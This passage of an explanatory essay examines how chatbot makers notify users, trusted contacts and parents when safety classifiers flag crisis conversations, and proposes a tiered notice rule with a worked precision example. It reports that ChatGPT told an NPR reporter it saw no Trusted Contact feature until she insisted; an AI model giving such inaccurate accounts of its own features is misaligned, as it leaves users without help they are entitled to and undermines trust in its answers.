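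A chatbot can also fail to offer help. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the researchers thought it should have made, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). The tests used prepared prompts, so the rate for real teenagers may differ.

### Warning the user before alerting a friend

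OpenAI's Trusted Contact, launched in May 2026, comes much closer to notifying users individually. The user names a contact, who must accept the role within a week of being invited. Before reviewers read a flagged conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may alert this contact. The alert gives only a general reason.

OpenAI promises not to send a conversation to human review or notify the contact unless the user gets the warning. A user who gets no warning can therefore conclude that neither has happened, which is rarely possible with silent systems.

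But the promise describes the Trusted Contact process, and OpenAI staff also review conversations for other reasons, such as threats of violence. For someone who has never named a contact, the lack of a warning doesn't prove that nobody has read her chats.

The warning also seems to omit something the user needs to know. As OpenAI describes it, ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her contact, but she would have to read the help page to learn that a stranger may read the conversation first. Adding one sentence about this review to the warning would fix the problem.

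OpenAI doesn't describe any message about the outcome either. If a reviewer dismisses the flag on the novelist's chapter, the novelist may spend the evening wondering whether anyone contacted her sister. A short message saying that nobody did would let her stop worrying, and sending it would take almost no extra work because the reviewer has already made the decision.

Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* quotes a version of the alert that first tells the contact the user "may be going through a difficult time." The contact learns about the discussion of suicide only after opening the details. The sample on OpenAI's help page mentions suicide immediately. A mild opening does less damage if the alert is wrong, but a busy contact might put off reading the rest.

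The contact largely decides what happens next. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* suggests keeping the conversation general at first, with openings such as "You have not seemed like yourself lately." This is kind, but it may not be true, since the contact may have noticed nothing before the alert. A user who had forgotten ChatGPT's warning could think that her friends had been watching her mood.

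OpenAI also suggests that a contact who can't reach the user consider trying another trusted person, and call emergency services if the user may be in immediate danger. So the alert can spread beyond the contact the user chose. If the novelist leaves her phone in the kitchen while she finishes her chapter, her sister might call a neighbor or, if frightened, the police. OpenAI can limit what it tells the sister, but she can still tell others, and a correction sent only to her might not reach the neighbor.

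All of this helps only people who have set the feature up. In September 2026, NPR reported that the feature was hard to find. The reporter used ChatGPT but had never seen it mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague created a new account and saw nothing about it during sign-up. When asked about it directly, ChatGPT said it wasn't seeing such a feature and suggested that the user might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself after the reporter insisted.

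The colleague had started by choosing a voice, which might explain the first answer, because OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact doesn't yet work in voice conversations. NPR's test involved only a few people, so it can't show how many users know about the feature. OpenAI could easily answer that, but it told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" and gave no numbers.

OpenAI also said that ChatGPT may suggest naming a contact to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before an emergency. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others. Someone who believes this would probably not ask a relative to be their contact. Lockman still thinks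 the feature could help some people, but she wants to see research before concluding that it saves lives.

### Alerts to parents

When a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI turns on safety alerts by default. The alerts cover serious self-harm concerns and behavior that may be associated with disordered eating. As with Trusted Contact, reviewers check the case first and the alerts include no transcript.

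OpenAI's instructions for parents don't mention warning the teenager before a parent is alerted, although adults get a warning before their trusted contact is alerted. A sixteen-year-old whose short story alarmed a reviewer might therefore hear about it first from her mother. From July 2027, California's Adam's Law will require companies it covers to tell the child when they notify a parent. A teenager can unlink her account at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if she does. This stops a teenager in danger from quietly turning off the alerts, but it also makes unlinking risky for a teenager with an abusive parent.

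OpenAI's new alerts about violent activity aren't meant to apply to fictional writing, according to a July 2026 update to *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the company's parental controls announcement. The post contains no similar exclusion for self-harm, so a teenager who writes a story about suicide has to rely on the reviewer to recognize it as fiction.

Meta introduced similar alerts for its own chatbot in July 2026. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), staff review every flagged chat before an alert goes out, and if they can't tell what the teenager meant, they alert the parent. Meta accepts that some of these alerts will have no real cause. Social Media Today's *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* reports that Meta would tell teenage users about the new feature, but this general notice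 doesn't tell a particular teenager that Meta has alerted her parents.

Alerts can also fail to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute received none from its new test accounts. In broader testing it received four, all from accounts with longer conversation histories, according to Indiana Public Media. Three concerned suicide or self-harm, and one concerned an eating disorder. OpenAI blames the missing alerts on a three-hour delay after accounts are linked, but Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, says the delay applied to only some of the test accounts.

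The four alerts are good evidence that the system works at least sometimes. They don't settle whether the delay explains the failures, because an account with a long history may differ from a new one in other ways. For example, the classifier may need several worrying conversations before it flags a user. (The institute has ties on both sides of this dispute. The Los Angeles Times notes that Common Sense Media sponsored Adam's Law and that the OpenAI Foundation is one of the institute's funders.)

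Even if OpenAI is entirely right, the delay can mislead parents. A father who links the accounts tonight because he is frightened for his son gets no alerts for the first three hours, and he may take the silence as good news. ChatGPT could tell him when the alerts will start. Parents who have never linked accounts may also misread the silence. Their teenagers still get the teen version of ChatGPT, but Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that the parents get no notifications. A parent who has only heard about the feature in the news may not realize this.

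### Designs that exist only as proposals

The simplest addition would be a visible label on the reply when the service switches models, such as "Another model answered because this message mentions suicide". The label could include a button to switch back. Users in the 2025 routing dispute had to work out for themselves that the model had changed and why.

Like any notice sent after every flag, the label would help some people learn how to avoid detection. A company could make this harder by keeping the label and the substitute model for the rest of the conversation, but then the novelist would get answers from the wrong model for longer, unless she used the button. A suspicious or elated person may also react badly to a diagnosis, so for signs of psychosis or mania the label would need vaguer but still true wording, such as "Another model answered for safety reasons."

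With a check-in question, the chatbot asks the novelist whether the chapter is about her. Chatbots sometimes do this already, and when Anthropic tests longer conversations, it checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions. The proposal would connect her answer to the flag. A separate system runs Claude's banner, so the novelist could explain herself fully to Claude and still have no assurance that the classifier would take her explanation into account. In the 2017 trial on Koko, flagged users could already tell the bot that they weren't in crisis. Because many people at risk deny it, her answer should be enough to change the model back but not to remove the helpline number.

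A log in the account settings could list each stored flag with its date, the passage that triggered it, what the company did, whether anyone read the conversation and when the record expires. ChatGPT already shows users their age category in a similar way. The novelist would no longer have to notice a message when it appeared, and she could correct several wrong flags at once.

But a controlling partner who picks up a user's phone could read the log's record of her worst moments, and the company might have to keep flags it would otherwise have deleted within the hour. The company could reduce both risks by requiring a password to view the log and listing only flags it has kept for another reason. It would also have to tell the user about serious entries, since she may never open the log.

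Under delayed notice, the company acts first and tells the user later when a warning could put her in danger. She loses the chance to stop the action, but she can still correct the record and find out who knows about the flag. The company could keep finding reasons to wait, so a delay needs a deadline. It should probably also ask whether this is a good moment before showing any details, since a man who has spent two weeks recovering might not want a notification about his worst evening while he is at work.

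Finally, users could choose in advance how ChatGPT responds to flags. While she is well, a user could set ChatGPT to tell her about every flag, ask her questions without mentioning flags, or tell her only if a person will read the conversation. She could also choose whether a flag switches her to a different model. Trusted Contact already works partly this way, because the user picks who will be notified before anything has gone wrong.

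NPR's difficulty in finding that feature suggests most people would never make these choices, so the default would apply to nearly everyone. People can also change their minds. Someone who asked for silence in January, when the question seemed abstract, might want to know in June that a stranger is about to read her messages. The company shouldn't treat a box she ticked months ago as permission for that.

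### A rule with tiers

These designs can be combined into one rule, in which the user learns more as the consequences become more serious or harder to see.

1. **A gentler tone or a helpline number.** The company describes the practice publicly, and the chatbot answers honestly if the user asks about it.
2. **A different model.** A label on the reply gives the reason and offers a way back.
3. **A stored flag.** The account log shows what the company recorded and when it will delete it.
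4. **A human reader, or an alert to someone else.** The user gets a message first, which tells her who will read or hear what.
5. **An emergency.** The company may act before telling her if a warning would be dangerous, and it tells her afterwards.

A company might try to avoid the fourth tier by replacing its human reviewers with a second AI model. Nobody would read the conversation, so the company could claim that it owed the user no notice. That is fair for the reading itself, since a second automated check reveals nothing to a stranger. But any alert that followed would be as serious as one sent after human review, and no person would have checked it. The duty to warn the user about an alert therefore can't depend on whether a human made the decision.

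The emergency tier is the hardest to write, partly because if a warning must come before a person reads the conversation, only the classifier can decide to withhold it, and the classifier may be wrong about most of the people it flags. One solution is to let the classifier skip the warning only when a message suggests that an attempt may be under way. The reviewer would then first decide whether telling the user is still dangerous. If it isn't, the notice goes out immediately. Otherwise it goes out within a fixed period, such as 72 hours, unless a second reviewer agrees to extend that period.

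Calls to emergency services will test this tier. Meta says it is building a way to contact them when an adult's or teenager's conversation with its chatbot suggests an imminent risk of suicide. Last year it made more than 19,000 such referrals for posts on Facebook and Instagram. People visited by the police will usually realize that something prompted the visit, but they still need the later notice because they may not know which post or message it was, or whether the company has kept a record.

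A company that makes an exception for emergencies and delays notice to some flagged users should publish how often it does so and how long those users wait. If it delays forty notices in a hundred rather than one, it is no longer making an emergency exception but is in effect flagging people silently, and no single user could detect this.

### The rule applied to one million flags

Suppose that a company's classifier flags one million people in a week with 12% precision. About 120,000 of the flags are correct and 880,000 are false. (All the other numbers in this example are invented.)

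Changing the wording of the notice can greatly reduce the number of people who receive a false message, without any change to the classifier. If the company tells everyone it flags "You may be at risk of suicide", it needlessly alarms 880,000 people. "This chat mentions suicide" is true of everyone who did mention it, including the novelist. If 95% of the false flags are on conversations that mention suicide, this message is wrong for only 44,000 people. It is also less informative for people at risk, so the company should put a helpline number beside it.

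To reduce a different problem, a more careful model could recheck the flags before anyone reads a conversation. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 90% of the false ones. Suppose also that one user in ten has a trusted contact, that only those users' conversations go to human reviewers, and that the reviewers send an alert for 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones they see.

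| Stage | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier: helpline banner | 120,000 | 880,000 | 12% |
| After the second model | 108,000 | 88,000 | 55% |
| Users with a contact: warning, then human review | 10,800 | 8,800 | 55% |
| Reviewers send an alert | 8,640 | 440 | 95% |

Of the two checks, only the second model can reduce the number of needless warnings, because users have to be warned before human reviewers read anything. It would cut the number of people not at risk who are warned that a stranger might read their chat from 88,000 to 8,800. The reviewers then reduce the wrong alerts from 8,800 to 440.

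The second model also reduces the number of reviewers the company needs. At five minutes per conversation, the 19,600 cases in the third row require about 41 full-time reviewers, compared with about 208 without the second model. The number of contacts who get a wrong alert falls from 4,400 to 440, but the company also sends 960 fewer correct alerts.

These benefits depend on the two models making different mistakes. If both models misread fiction in the same way, the second might remove only half of the false flags. The company would then send 44,000 needless warnings and 2,200 wrong alerts.

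When the mildest help comes first and no later decision withdraws it, people still get some help if a later check wrongly removes their flag. The second model drops 1,200 correct flags on users with a contact, but those users have already seen the banner. The reviewers drop another 2,160, and by then ChatGPT has also encouraged those users to contact their friend.

The wording can also become more direct as precision improves. When 12% of flags are correct, the company has little basis for any claim about the user's state of mind. About 19 in 20 of the alerts that eventually go out are correct, so the company can reasonably tell a contact that there is a serious concern, as long as it adds that the alert may be wrong.

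How cautious the reviewers should be is a separate choice. If they followed Meta's policy and sent an alert whenever they were unsure, they might approve 95% of the correct flags and 30% of the false ones, which would mean 10,260 correct alerts and 2,640 wrong ones. Each extra correct alert would come with about 1.4 extra wrong ones. Many people would accept that if the alert were a text message to a sister who will phone to check in, but they might not if it went to the police.

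The largest loss in the example comes from people who have no trusted contact, who make up 108,000 of the 120,000 at risk. The company cannot alert anyone they know, however accurate its classifier and reviewers are. Making both checks perfect for the rest would add at most 3,360 correct alerts. If the share of users with a contact rose from one in ten to one in five, and the users who added one were as likely to be at risk as the others, the company would send 8,640 more correct alerts and 440 more wrong ones. Mentioning the feature on a sign-up screen might therefore do more good than improving the classifier.
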